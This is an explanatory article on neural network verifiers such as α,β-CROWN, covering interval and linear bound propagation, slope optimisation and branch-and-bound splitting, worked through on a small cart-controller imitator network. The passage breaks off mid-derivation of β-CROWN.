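# Bound-propagation neural network verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, and their use on controllers learned by imitation

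## What does a verifier prove about a neural network controller?

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network satisfies a stated condition for every input in a given set. It analyses the network's weights rather than a record of past behaviour, and it returns a proof, an input that violates the condition, or no answer. Bound-propagation verifiers, of which α,β-CROWN ("alpha-beta-CROWN") is the best known, compute guaranteed limits on the network's outputs over the whole input set at once. If those limits are too loose to prove or disprove the condition, they split the set and try again. Much of the early research concerned image classifiers, where a change to a picture too small to see can change the label. Control engineers have since applied the same tools to networks that control machines, many of which were trained to imitate another controller, such as a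 slow optimisation program or a person.

### Networks, properties and answers

A feed-forward network is a function that takes in a vector of numbers and returns another, always giving the same output for the same input. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights Wᵢ, adds a vector of biases bᵢ, and applies a simple nonlinear function σ to every entry. Layer i therefore computes zᵢ = σ(Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where z₀ is the network's input, though the last layer usually omits σ. The most widely used σ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of a layer is called a neuron, and a ReLU neuron is "on" when the value entering it is positive and "off" when it is negative.

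A ReLU network computes a linear function once the on/off state of every neuron is fixed, so the network as a whole is piecewise linear. It is hard to verify because there can be many pieces, since n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on every network is unlikely to exist.

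A property consists of a set of allowed inputs and a condition that the output must meet for every input in that set. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Arnon and colleagues, 2019) writes this as an implication: if x is in the set X, then f(x) is in the set Y. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a deliberately trivial example in which f(x) = x, the allowed inputs are all x within 0.1 of 1, and the output must be at least 1. This property is false because x = 0.99 is an allowed input and its output is less than 1.

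α,β-CROWN works with a standard form, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, set out for control engineers. The user folds the output condition into a single function F and asks for a proof that F(x) > 0 for all x in a box, meaning a lower and an upper limit for each input separately. To show that an output stays below some limit, F is the limit minus the output. The whole problem then comes down to whether the smallest value of F on the box is positive.

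The tool reports one of three results: verified, falsified or unknown. "Falsified" means that it has found a counterexample, an input from the allowed set whose output breaks the condition, and anyone can check that by running the network once. "Unknown" often means only that time ran out. At VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for these tools, the time limit is part of the problem, alongside the network and the property. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that when two tools disagree, the burden of proof falls on the one that claims a violation, which has to produce a valid counterexample. (The competition's files describe the counterexample and not the property, so its tools answer "unsat", no such input exists, where α,β-CROWN's own interface has "verified", and "sat" where it has "falsified".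 This confuses most people once.)

A verifier is sound if it never reports "verified" when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with a proof or a counterexample. Usage varies a little, and *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calls an algorithm sound only if its counterexamples are also genuine.

An unsound verifier can claim to prove a property that is false, which defeats its purpose. The error can also go unnoticed. *SoundnessBench* (2024) points out that when one tool claims a proof and no other tool can find a counterexample, there is no ready way to test the claim. Incompleteness is a milder defect. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, describe the usual incomplete verifier as one that computes a provable lower bound on F. If the bound is positive, the property holds. If it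 is negative, the true minimum of F may still be positive, and the tool cannot tell. An "unknown" result may therefore come from a loose bound and not a bad network. A complete verifier is only guaranteed to reach an answer given unlimited time, so with a ten-minute limit it can also end undecided.

### Controllers and their imitators

A controller turns the state of a machine into an action. Control engineers call the machine, or their model of it, the plant. Its state is the list of numbers that determines what happens next, typically positions and speeds. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) writes the plant as x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), where u is the action and w an outside disturbance, and the controller (or "policy" in machine learning) as a function u = π(x). Plant and controller together form the closed loop. Each action changes the state,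 and the new state determines the next action. Without disturbances, the closed loop is a single function of the state, x_{k+1} = f(x_k, π(x_k)).

A proof's scope depends on which of these functions the user gives the verifier. If F is the network alone, the proof covers the controller's action in one state at a time, for example that it never commands more than the motor can deliver. Whether the machine comes to rest or stays on the road depends on the closed loop, so proving either requires F to include a model of the plant as well. α,β-CROWN accepts such combinations because it works on computation graphs, which can represent any function built from elementary operations such as additions, multiplications and ReLUs. The proof then holds for the model, and applies to the real machine only as far as the model is accurate.

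One of the simplest ways to train a controller network is to have it imitate an existing controller, called the expert. The expert may be a person, a written control law, a lookup table, another network or an optimiser. A common optimiser is model predictive control (MPC), which Hose, Weisgerber and Trimpe (2025), in *The Mini Wheelbot*, use on a small robot that balances on a single wheel. MPC finds the sequence of actions that minimises a cost over a predicted future, applies only the first action, and then repeats the optimisation from the new state.

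Speed is the usual reason for replacing an expert of this kind with a network. MPC must finish its optimisation before the next action is due, and a small onboard computer may be too slow. *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025) reports that exact MPC consistently missed the wrench's 1-millisecond control cycle, while a network that imitated it ran in real time. A feed-forward network's running time is also predictable, because it performs the same number of multiplications and additions in every state. Memory is a second reason. A lookup table may be too large for the hardware, and a network can replace it using a fraction of the space, as in the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. For tasks learned from human experts, the reason is that nobody has a formula to run. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet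 cup, which people can demonstrate but would struggle to specify.

Behaviour cloning, the basic method for copying an expert, treats imitation as supervised learning. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the engineer collects expert demonstrations, chooses a network architecture and defines a loss function, and training then solves a regression problem. Each demonstration pairs a state with the action that the expert took there. The loss measures the discrepancy between the network's action and the expert's, and training minimises it "on average, over the expert demonstrations" (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025).

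*Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods and notes that MPC can guarantee that a machine respects its constraints, relative to a particular model of the machine. That guarantee does not automatically carry over to the imitator, which is a different function, fitted to the expert at finitely many states. A small average loss does not limit the error at any state outside the data, which is the reason to verify the imitator.

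### A running example

A very small case makes these terms concrete. It is artificial: no training run produced the network, and its weights are round numbers so that the arithmetic fits on a line. The plant is a cart on a straight track with position p and velocity v, both between −1 and 1. It obeys

p′ = v, v′ = −u,

where the prime stands for the rate of change over time (time runs continuously here, not in steps) and the action u is a push towards negative positions. The expert is the control law

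u = 2p + v.

It pushes the cart back in proportion to its distance from the centre and damps its motion, much as a spring with a shock absorber would. The imitator is

u = ReLU(p + v) + ReLU(p − v) + v.

Two hidden neurons receive p + v and p − v. The output adds up what they pass on, plus v itself, which a direct connection carries around the hidden layer. (Anyone who objects to the direct connection can replace it with two more neurons, because v = ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v).) Two neurons allow four on/off patterns, and all four occur:

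| p + v | p − v | Imitator's action u |
|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 2p + v |
| positive | negative | p + 2v |
| negative | positive | p |
| negative | negative | v |

The demonstrations come only from states with p ≥ |v|, a triangle that makes up a quarter of the square of possible states. Neither neuron's input is negative anywhere in that triangle, so the imitator's action is 2p + v, the same as the expert's, and the behaviour cloning training loss is zero. The data placed no constraint on the network in the other three quarters of the square.

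Now suppose that the cart's actuator, the motor that carries out the command, can deliver at most 3.5. The first property to prove is that the imitator's command u is at most 3.5 for every p and v in [−1, 1]. In α,β-CROWN's standard form, F(p, v) = 3.5 − u and the box is the square. The strict inequality F > 0 is slightly stronger than the property, so proving it is enough. This property concerns only the network, so proving it would not show whether the cart ever settles at the centre.

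Testing many states can miss a violation. If the limit were lowered to 2.9, the property would be false, because the imitator commands 3 at p = 1, v = 1. But the states that break this limit fill only one part in 1,200 of the square, at that corner, and a test on 1,000 states drawn uniformly at random would miss all of them about 43% of the time. The engineer would then see 1,000 passes, just as if the property were true. More samples would only shrink the violating region that the test could miss. The Mini Wheelbot's state has ten variables instead of two, and a corner of similar width takes up a far smaller share of a ten-dimensional space. If a sound verifier returns "verified", no state in the box violates the property.

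### The tools

Before 2017, dedicated verifiers could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues published that year, extended the simplex method (a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities) to ReLU neurons. It split a neuron into its on and off cases only when necessary, and proved properties of the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks. Reluplex was exact but slow. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) reported that it could take several hours to answer a single robustness question on a network of that size. The paper introduced CROWN, which encloses each nonlinear operation between two simple functions, usually linear ones. CROWN produced a guaranteed bound for a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about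 a minute on one processor core, though a bound is a weaker answer than the exact value Reluplex was designed to find. *Fast and Complete* (2020) used such bounds in a systematic splitting search on graphics processors, and reported speedups of up to five times over the best verifiers of the day. Wang and colleagues then made the bounds take full account of the splits, and the tool that combined these ideas, α,β-CROWN, won VNN-COMP in 2021 and again in 2026. The 13 tools that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026 use a variety of methods. Bright resembles α,β-CROWN in combining bound propagation with splitting. CORA and PyRAT propagate zonotopes (symmetric, flat-sided shapes) through the network, nnenum and NNV use a more flexible kind of shape called the star set, and NeuralSAT uses a search method from solvers for logical formulas. SobolBox mainly looks for counterexamples by sampling and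 optimisation, and its "unsat" answers are unsound, according to its own description. A team at Stony Brook University had the AI coding agent Claude Code write Vibecheck over two months.

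## How does linear bound propagation limit a network's outputs?

Bound propagation obtains its guaranteed lower limit on F by enclosing every operation in the network and combining these enclosures layer by layer. (In verification papers u usually means an upper bound, in control an action. From here on u is the bound, and the cart's action appears as a word.)

### Interval arithmetic

The simplest method bounds each neuron's value with an interval. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) treats the network as a chain of basic functions, each with its own bounding rule. For a function that never decreases, such as ReLU, the bounds are its values at the two ends of the input interval. A weighted sum is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight is at its lower limit.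 The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice, because each neuron has two numbers instead of one.

In the running example the imitator computes

action = ReLU(p + v) + ReLU(p − v) + v

with p and v between −1 and 1. Both p + v and p − v lie in [−2, 2], so both ReLU outputs lie in [0, 2]. Adding v gives an action between −1 and 5. The lower limit is exact, but the true maximum is 3. An action of 5 would require p + v = 2, p − v = 2 and v = 1 all at once, and p + v reaches 2 only at v = 1 while p − v reaches 2 only at v = −1. Interval arithmetic keeps a range for each neuron and discards the fact that the neurons depend on the same inputs. In the plainest case, with x in [−1, 1], it puts x − x between −2 and 2.

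The error tends to grow with depth, since each layer combines ranges that are already too wide. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) measured the effect on a Transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) trained to classify the sentiment of sentences. The Transformer classified 82% of the test sentences correctly. Interval arithmetic could prove for only 0.6% of them that the answer stays correct when one word changes to a synonym, whereas their best linear bounds proved it for 65%. On an LSTM, an older recurrent architecture, neither method proved anything useful. Intervals do much better on networks that were trained using them. A Transformer trained that way lost a few points of accuracy, but intervals alone verified 76.9% of the sentences.

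### Two lines around each ReLU

CROWN encloses each neuron between linear functions of the inputs instead of constants, so it can keep track of what neurons share. The weighted sums in a network are already linear and need no approximation. Only the nonlinearity does, and for a ReLU with input z and pre-activation bounds l ≤ z ≤ u there are three cases:

| Pre-activation bounds | Lower line | Upper line |
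|---|---|---|
| l ≥ 0 (always on) | z | z |
| u ≤ 0 (always off) | 0 | 0 |
| l < 0 < u (unstable) | αz, for any α in [0, 1] | u(z − l)/(u − l) |

Stable neurons therefore add no error. For an unstable neuron, the upper line joins the end points of the ReLU's graph over the interval, (l, 0) and (u, u). It is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l). The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope α from 0 to 1. It never rises above the ReLU, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

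Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 when u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. That area is αl²/2 on the negative side plus (1 − α)u²/2 on the positive side. The sum is linear in α, so its minimum is at α = 0 or α = 1. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave both lines the same slope, u/(u − l). On image classifiers, the adaptive rule certified input perturbations up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin did, but took roughly twice as long to run. Minimising the area is only a rule of thumb and can give the wrong slope, as the cart example will show.

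### The backward pass

Suppose the verifier needs a lower limit on F = a₁ReLU(z₁) + … + aₙReLU(zₙ) + c, a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a constant. CROWN finds this limit by working back from F towards the input.

1. It replaces each ReLU(zⱼ) by a line in zⱼ. If the coefficient aⱼ is positive, a smaller ReLU output means a smaller F, so the lower line is the safe choice. If aⱼ is negative, multiplying by it reverses the inequality, and the upper line is the safe one.
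2. It writes each zⱼ as the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and collects terms. This gives one new coefficient for each neuron of that layer, plus a constant.
3. It repeats both steps until only the network's inputs remain, which leaves a linear function below F on the whole box.
4. It minimises that function by setting each input with a positive coefficient to its lower limit and each input with a negative coefficient to its upper limit.

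The same procedure gives an upper limit if the two lines are swapped and the last step takes a maximum. In matrix form, steps 1 and 2 for a lower limit turn a row of coefficients a into (a⁺D_low + a⁻D_up)W, where a⁺ and a⁻ hold the positive and negative entries of a, the diagonal matrices D_low and D_up hold the slopes of the lower and upper lines, and W is the layer's weight matrix. Graphics processors compute these matrix products quickly.

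For the cart, both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Both have coefficient +1 in the action, and an upper limit therefore uses the upper line twice:

action ≤ (p + v)/2 + 1 + (p − v)/2 + 1 + v = p + v + 2.

Its maximum over the square is 4, at p = v = 1. The terms +v/2 and −v/2 cancelled, which could not happen with intervals. The remaining error of 1 comes from the neuron with input p − v. At p = v = 1 that input is 0, but the neuron's upper line gives 1 instead of 0. The line for p + v gives the correct value there, 2.

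The action stays below the actuator limit of 3.5 if F = 3.5 − action is positive. Interval bounds give F ≥ −1.5 and CROWN gives F ≥ −0.5. Neither lower bound is positive, so both methods leave the property undecided, although it is true.

A lower limit on the action uses the lower lines. Because u = |l|, the area rule of Zhang and colleagues sets both slopes to 1, and the result is

action ≥ (p + v) + (p − v) + v = 2p + v ≥ −3.

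This lower bound of −3 is looser than the −1 from plain intervals. CROWN is usually, but not always, tighter than interval arithmetic. Xu and colleagues point out that with all lower slopes at 0, the linear relaxation is provably tighter than the interval one, and here it gives [−1, 4] against [−1, 5]. They also write the area rule with a strict inequality, u > |l|, which picks slope 0 in a tie like this one. The two versions of the rule therefore give lower limits for the cart that differ by 2. A loose bound can still be good enough. If the actuator's limit in the negative direction is −3.5, a lower bound of −3 proves that the imitator respects it.

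### Where the pre-activation bounds come from

The lines for an unstable neuron depend on l and u, so these must be computed before the backward pass starts. In the first layer, each z is a linear function of the inputs, so its exact limits over a box are easy to compute. In deeper layers, the tightest of the usual methods treats each neuron as the network's output and runs a separate backward pass for it. CROWN works from the first layer to the last, so each pass can use the lines already computed for earlier layers.

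These extra passes take most of the time. For a network with m layers of n neurons, one backward pass to bound a single number takes about as many operations as running the network, on the order of mn². There are about mn neurons to bound, so the total grows as m²n³, as Zhang and colleagues report. On one processor thread, their code took about 4 seconds per image for a network with four layers of 1,024 neurons and around 20 seconds for one with seven layers.

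Cheaper methods can supply the intermediate bounds instead. One is interval arithmetic. Another is forward propagation, which carries a pair of linear functions of the inputs from layer to layer and costs about as many network runs as there are inputs. That is expensive for an image with thousands of pixels and modest for a controller with ten state variables. Xu and colleagues compare the methods on a network small enough to check by hand. Its inputs are x₁ in [−2, 2] and x₂ in [−1, 3], and its layers are

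a = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), b = ReLU(−3x₁ + 4x₂),

output = −2·ReLU(4a − 2b) + ReLU(2a + b).

They set every free lower slope to 0. In the table, "one run" means one evaluation of the network, and the last line is a direct calculation.

| Method | Cost | Range of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | about one run | −56 to 32 |
| Forward linear bounds | one run per input | −56 to 24.3 |
| Backward linear bounds, with intermediate bounds from the forward method | one run per output, plus the forward method | −42 to 24.3 |
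| True range | | −33 to 18.9 |

The forward and backward methods use the same lines here, but the backward method's lower limit is tighter by 14. Neuron a affects the output through two paths. Its coefficient is −3.5 through ReLU(4a − 2b), whose upper line has slope 28/64, and +2 through ReLU(2a + b), which is always on. The backward method adds these to get −1.5 before choosing one line for a. The forward method has already replaced a with its upper line on one path and its lower line on the other. This treats a as if it could be large and small at the same time, which is a milder form of the error in interval arithmetic.

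### Why the result is sound

At every stage of the backward pass, F is at least as large as a weighted sum of neuron values plus a constant. The two are equal at the start. Each step then replaces a neuron with its lower bounding line if its coefficient is positive, or its upper bounding line if its coefficient is negative. This never raises the sum, so the inequality still holds. When only the inputs remain, the sum is a linear function that never exceeds F on the box. Xu and colleagues prove this for arbitrary networks by induction over the replacements, and the proof holds for any slopes between 0 and 1 that the verifier chooses.

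The proof depends on the pre-activation bounds, because the upper line lies above the ReLU only between l and u. If a neuron in the cart's imitator could reach z = 3 but the verifier used u = 2, the line would give 2.5 where the ReLU gives 3, and every bound built on that neuron could be false. The proof therefore has to go layer by layer. The first layer's bounds are exact, so the second layer's bounds are valid, and so on to the output. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, which computers do not provide.

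### Optimising the slopes

Since any slopes in [0, 1] give a valid bound, a verifier can search for the best ones. This is α-CROWN, which *Fast and Complete* introduced. The bound is a function of all the slopes, and the same software that computes gradients for training can compute its gradient with respect to each of them. The verifier takes a few steps uphill, clips every slope back into [0, 1], and keeps the highest lower limit that it finds. Each step costs another backward pass. It can stop at any point without risk to soundness, because an unfinished search only leaves a looser bound. (The formula in *Fast and Complete* prints a minimum over the slopes where the tightest lower limit needs a maximum. Wang and colleagues have the maximum.)

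For the cart, slopes α₁ and α₂ give

action ≥ α₁(p + v) + α₂(p − v) + v = (α₁ + α₂)p + (1 + α₁ − α₂)v.

Neither coefficient can be negative, so the linear bound is lowest at p = v = −1, where it equals −(1 + 2α₁). Slopes of 1 give a lower limit of −3, the Fast-Lin slopes of 1/2 give −2, and α₁ = 0 gives −1. The gradient of this limit is −2 with respect to α₁ and 0 with respect to α₂. Starting from 1 with a step size of 0.25, α₁ moves to 0.5 and then to 0, where the search ends. With α₂ still at 1, the linear bound is action ≥ p. The limit of −1 is exact because the imitator commands −1 at p = v = −1.

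The upper limit stays at 4 because both neurons have positive coefficients, so it depends only on their upper lines, whose slopes are fixed. Proving the limit of 3.5 therefore requires splitting the problem.

α-CROWN's bounds are naturally compared with those from a linear program, the problem of minimising a linear function under linear inequalities. Earlier verifiers built one by constraining each unstable neuron's output to be at least 0, at least z, and at most the upper line, which together form a triangle around the ReLU. CROWN replaces the two lower constraints with a single line αz between them, so a badly chosen α gives a weaker bound than the linear program. With the best slopes and the same pre-activation bounds, CROWN gives exactly the linear program's bound. Wang and colleagues prove this by showing that choosing slopes amounts to choosing values for the variables of the linear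 program's dual, a companion problem whose maximum equals the original minimum.

α-CROWN can also do better than such a linear program, because the pre-activation bounds of deeper layers come from backward passes with slopes of their own. Optimising those slopes narrows l and u, which shrinks the triangle itself. A linear program takes l and u as constants, and in most earlier verifiers they came from a cheap method with unoptimised slopes.

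In the small network of Xu and colleagues, the output's lower limit of −42 uses the range −36 to 28 for 4a − 2b. With that range held fixed, the best slopes raise the limit to −40.7, and no linear program with the same intermediate bounds can give a higher one. But the upper end of the range also depends on the slope of b's lower line. Raising that slope from 0 to 7/24 reduces the upper end from 28 to 24.5. This tightens the upper line for ReLU(4a − 2b) and raises the output's lower limit to −36.75, compared with a true minimum of −33.

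The slope that gives 24.5 is about 0.29, while the best slope for the same neuron in the final pass is about 0.07, so each intermediate bound needs its own slopes. Wang and colleagues calculate that the number of slopes grows as L²d² for L layers of d neurons, and they reduce this to L²d by letting all the neurons in a layer share one set. The joint problem is not concave, so the search may end at a local optimum, but any bound it finds is still valid.

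The claim that α-CROWN beats linear programming therefore applies to the usual linear program, which uses quickly computed intermediate bounds. Solving a separate linear program for every neuron in every layer would be at least as tight, since narrower intermediate bounds can only shrink the triangles. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, that method was orders of magnitude slower than CROWN. Linear-programming solvers are also hard to run in parallel on graphics processors, while bound propagation can process many problems there at once.

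### From networks to computation graphs

Early versions of these methods covered plain feed-forward networks, and researchers derived the bounds by hand for each new architecture. Xu and colleagues replaced this with a general algorithm that accepts any computation graph, and a software library, auto_LiRPA (LiRPA stands for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis), which α,β-CROWN uses to compute its bounds. Each type of operation has a rule that converts the coefficients on its output into coefficients on its inputs, plus a constant. For a weighted sum the rule is a matrix product, and for a ReLU it is a choice between two lines.

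A value that feeds several operations receives a coefficient from each, and the algorithm adds them up. It processes an operation only after every later operation that uses its result has passed its coefficients back. The cart's imitator uses v three times. For the upper limit, v receives 1 from the direct connection, 1/2 from p + v and −1/2 from p − v. These add up to 1, the coefficient of v in p + v + 2. Automatic differentiation traverses the graph in much the same way, with derivatives in place of coefficients.

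Linear bound propagation can also handle variation in quantities other than the network's inputs. Xu and colleagues let a network's weights vary within a small ball and bounded the training loss over all weights in that ball. An engineer could similarly give the controlled system's mass a range instead of a single value.

Verifying a controller together with its plant requires bounding operations that a ReLU network does not have. For smooth curves such as tanh and sine, the bounding lines are chords and tangents. Li and colleagues describe the bounds for sine on an interval within [−π, π]. If the interval is entirely positive, the curve bends downwards, so the chord between its end points lies below it and any tangent lies above it. On [0, 1], this gives 0.84x ≤ sin x ≤ 0.878x + 0.041, with the tangent taken at 0.5. If the interval is entirely negative, the chord is the upper bound and a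 tangent is the lower bound. If the interval contains zero, both bounds are tangents, chosen so that neither crosses the curve within the interval. Zhang and colleagues use binary search to find the corresponding tangent points for tanh and similar functions, and report that these functions add only about 20% to the running time.

A product xy depends on two varying quantities, so flat planes take the place of the lines. If x is at least l_x and y is at least l_y, then (x − l_x)(y − l_y) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

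xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y.

The other combinations of limits give one more lower plane and two upper planes, known as the McCormick envelopes. Any weighted average of the two lower planes is also a valid lower plane, so the weight is a free parameter, much like the slope α. The error can be large. For example, when x and y are both in [−1, 1], the planes allow any value between −1 and 1 at x = y = 0, where the product is 0. The largest gap is a quarter of the product of the two interval widths, so halving both widths divides it by four.

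Some properties involve derivatives. Stability in continuous time, for example, depends on the gradient of a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function that has to decrease as the machine moves. Li and colleagues add nodes to the computation graph that calculate the derivatives by the chain rule, then bound the extended graph like any other. The derivative of a ReLU is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, so an unstable neuron contributes a value between 0 and 1. In the cart's imitator, the action's rate of change with p is the sum of two such terms, so it lies between 0 and 2. Its rate of change with v is 1 plus the first term minus the second, so it also lies between 0 and 2. All four limits are exact because the actions in the four regions of the square, 2p + v, p + 2v, p and v, attain them.

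## How does branch-and-bound turn loose bounds into a proof?

CROWN's upper bound of 4 on the cart's action does not prove that the action stays within the actuator limit of 3.5, and no choice of slopes lowers that bound. Branch-and-bound divides the set of states into parts and bounds each part separately. On a smaller part, the neurons' intervals are narrower and some neurons no longer change sign, so the relaxation has less error. The parts together cover the whole set, so a positive lower bound on F in every part proves the property.

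### Attack, bound, split

Li and colleagues give the sequence that α,β-CROWN usually follows on control problems:

1. It searches for a counterexample by projected gradient descent. Starting from a large batch of inputs, it moves each one in the direction that lowers F and returns to the box any input that has left it. If one of them violates the condition, the answer is "falsified".
2. If the attack fails, it computes one bound over the whole box. A positive lower limit on F means "verified".
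3. Otherwise it splits the box, bounds the parts, discards those with a positive lower limit and splits the others again. It also keeps attacking inside the parts, where a counterexample may be easier to find.
4. It stops when no part is left ("verified"), when an attack succeeds ("falsified") or when time runs out ("unknown").

It makes sense to attack before splitting, because an attack takes little compute and splitting cannot prove a false property. Random tests could easily miss the violation when the cart's limit was 2.9, but gradient descent finds it from practically any starting state, because the action rises towards the corner p = v = 1 from almost everywhere in the square. On larger networks, the descent can end in a local minimum of F and miss a violation, so a proof of safety can't rely on a failed attack.

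The third step takes most of the time on a hard problem, but the parts don't depend on each other's results, so a graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of them at once. If the search stops early, the smallest lower limit among the current parts is still a valid lower limit for the whole set. Wang and colleagues tested a limited search on a network with five layers of 100 neurons that classifies handwritten digits. It verified 69.9% of the images, compared with 16% for CROWN alone. No verifier could have verified more than 84.2%.

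If a property has several conditions that must all hold, the verifier can check each one separately. For the cart, a single bound already proved that the action stays above −3.5, so the verifier needs splitting only to prove the upper limit.

### Splitting inputs or neurons

A verifier can either cut the box in half along one input or pick an unstable neuron and consider the states where the neuron is on separately from those where it is off. The neuron is then stable in each part, so it no longer adds any error.

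Take the cart and split on the sign of p + v first. Where p + v ≤ 0, that neuron outputs 0, and the upper line for the other one gives

action ≤ (p − v)/2 + 1 + v = (p + v)/2 + 1,

which is at most 2 over the square. That is below 3.5, so this part needs no more work. Where p + v ≥ 0, the neuron outputs p + v, and

action ≤ (p + v) + (p − v)/2 + 1 + v = 3(p + v)/2 + 1,

which still reaches 4. The remaining error comes from the neuron with input p − v, so the next split is on its sign. If it is on, the action is exactly 2p + v, and if it is off, the action is exactly p + 2v. Neither exceeds 3.

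| Part of the square | Upper limit on the action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 4 | split on p + v |
| p + v ≤ 0 | 2 | proved |
| p + v ≥ 0 | 4 | split on p − v |
| p + v ≥ 0 and p − v ≥ 0 | 3 | proved |
| p + v ≥ 0 and p − v ≤ 0 | 3 | proved |

The splits form a tree, and its three leaves (the parts that need no further splitting) prove that the imitator never commands more than 3.5.

Splitting the inputs takes longer here. Cutting the square at v = 0 narrows the intervals of both neurons but leaves both unstable. For v ≥ 0, p + v lies in [−1, 2] and p − v in [−2, 1], so the upper lines are 2(p + v + 1)/3 and (p − v + 2)/3. The upper bound on the action falls only to 11/3 (about 3.67) in this half. In the other half it is 7/3, which is low enough.

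| Part of the square | Upper limit on the action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| v ≤ 0 | 7/3 | proved |
| v ≥ 0 | 11/3 | split at p = 0 |
| v ≥ 0 and p ≤ 0 | 2 | proved |
| v ≥ 0 and p ≥ 0 | 7/2 | split at p = 1/2 |
| v ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ p ≤ 1/2 | 8/3 | proved |
| v ≥ 0 and p ≥ 1/2 | 10/3 | proved |

The limit of 7/2 in the fourth row would be enough to prove "at most 3.5", but not the strict inequality F > 0 that α,β-CROWN works with. Proving that takes one more split, so the proof has four leaves instead of three.

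Whether to split inputs or neurons depends mostly on the number of inputs. A controller may have two to a dozen, and halving each of them once produces at most a few thousand boxes. A small colour image has 3,072, which would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Verifiers for image classifiers therefore split neurons, and only the unstable ones need splitting. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) leaves the ACAS Xu benchmark out of its evaluation of neuron splitting because the benchmark's low number of inputs calls for input splitting. According to the tool descriptions in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), PyRAT splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both at the same time.

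Input splitting also helps in control because a smaller input box narrows the range of every operation in the computation graph, including the sines and products in a plant model, which have no on and off states to split. Li and colleagues use input splitting as the standard method for this kind of problem in their tutorial.

### Choosing the next split

For inputs, the simplest rule cuts the longest side of the box. That can waste effort on an input that barely affects F. The rule that Li and colleagues usually prefer uses the linear function that bound propagation has already computed, F(x) ≥ a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b, and splits the input with the largest value of

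|aᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ),

where lᵢ and uᵢ are the limits of input i in the current box. This product is the amount by which the linear function changes as input i crosses the box. Cutting that side in half raises the lower limit in one of the halves by half the product, even before the verifier recomputes the relaxation. The other half still contains the corner where the linear function is lowest, so its limit can improve only through tighter lines.

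On the whole square, F ≥ 1.5 − p − v, so p and v tie with a score of 2. In the half with v ≥ 0, the bound is F ≥ 13/6 − p − 4v/3. The score for p is 1 × 2 = 2 and the score for v is 4/3 × 1 = 4/3, so the next cut is through p, even though v has the larger coefficient. The rule takes little computation because the coefficients come from the bound, but it does not account for how much the relaxation will tighten after a cut. Li and colleagues note that it does not always do better than cutting the longest side.

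A common rule for choosing which neuron to split is BaBSR, which estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the best few candidates from BaBSR, computes bounds for the parts each split would create, and keeps the candidate with the largest improvement. Researchers have also trained graph neural networks to choose the neuron.

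The cart shows why the extra check can pay. Its two neurons have the same limits, −2 and 2, and the same coefficient in the action, so an estimate based on those numbers alone rates them equally. Their effects differ, though. Splitting on p + v leaves one part with a limit of 4, as above. If the verifier starts with p − v instead, the limits are

- p − v ≥ 0: action = ReLU(p + v) + p ≤ 3p/2 + v/2 + 1 ≤ 3,
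- p − v ≤ 0: action = ReLU(p + v) + v ≤ p/2 + 3v/2 + 1 ≤ 3,

and the proof needs only two leaves. FSB would find this by bounding both candidates. Wang and colleagues measured the difference on a small image classifier, where their verifier averaged about 510,000 branches per property with BaBSR and 208,000 with FSB.

### β-CROWN: using the split constraint

The limit of 2 for the part with p + v ≤ 0 is loose, because the action there never exceeds 1. The linear function (p + v)/2 + 1 reaches its maximum of 2 at p = v = 1, which lies outside this part. Plain CROWN replaces the split neuron with 0 but does not enforce the condition p + v ≤ 0 that justifies doing so, so it still searches the whole square for the worst case.

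Earlier verifiers dealt with this by solving a linear program for each part, with the split as an additional constraint. β-CROWN puts the constraint into the bound with a multiplier β ≥ 0. In the part with p + v ≤ 0, β(p + v) is never positive. Adding it to a lower bound on F can only lower the bound there, so the result is valid:

F ≥ 2.5 − (p + v)/2 + β(p + v) = 2.5 + (β − 1/2)(p + v).

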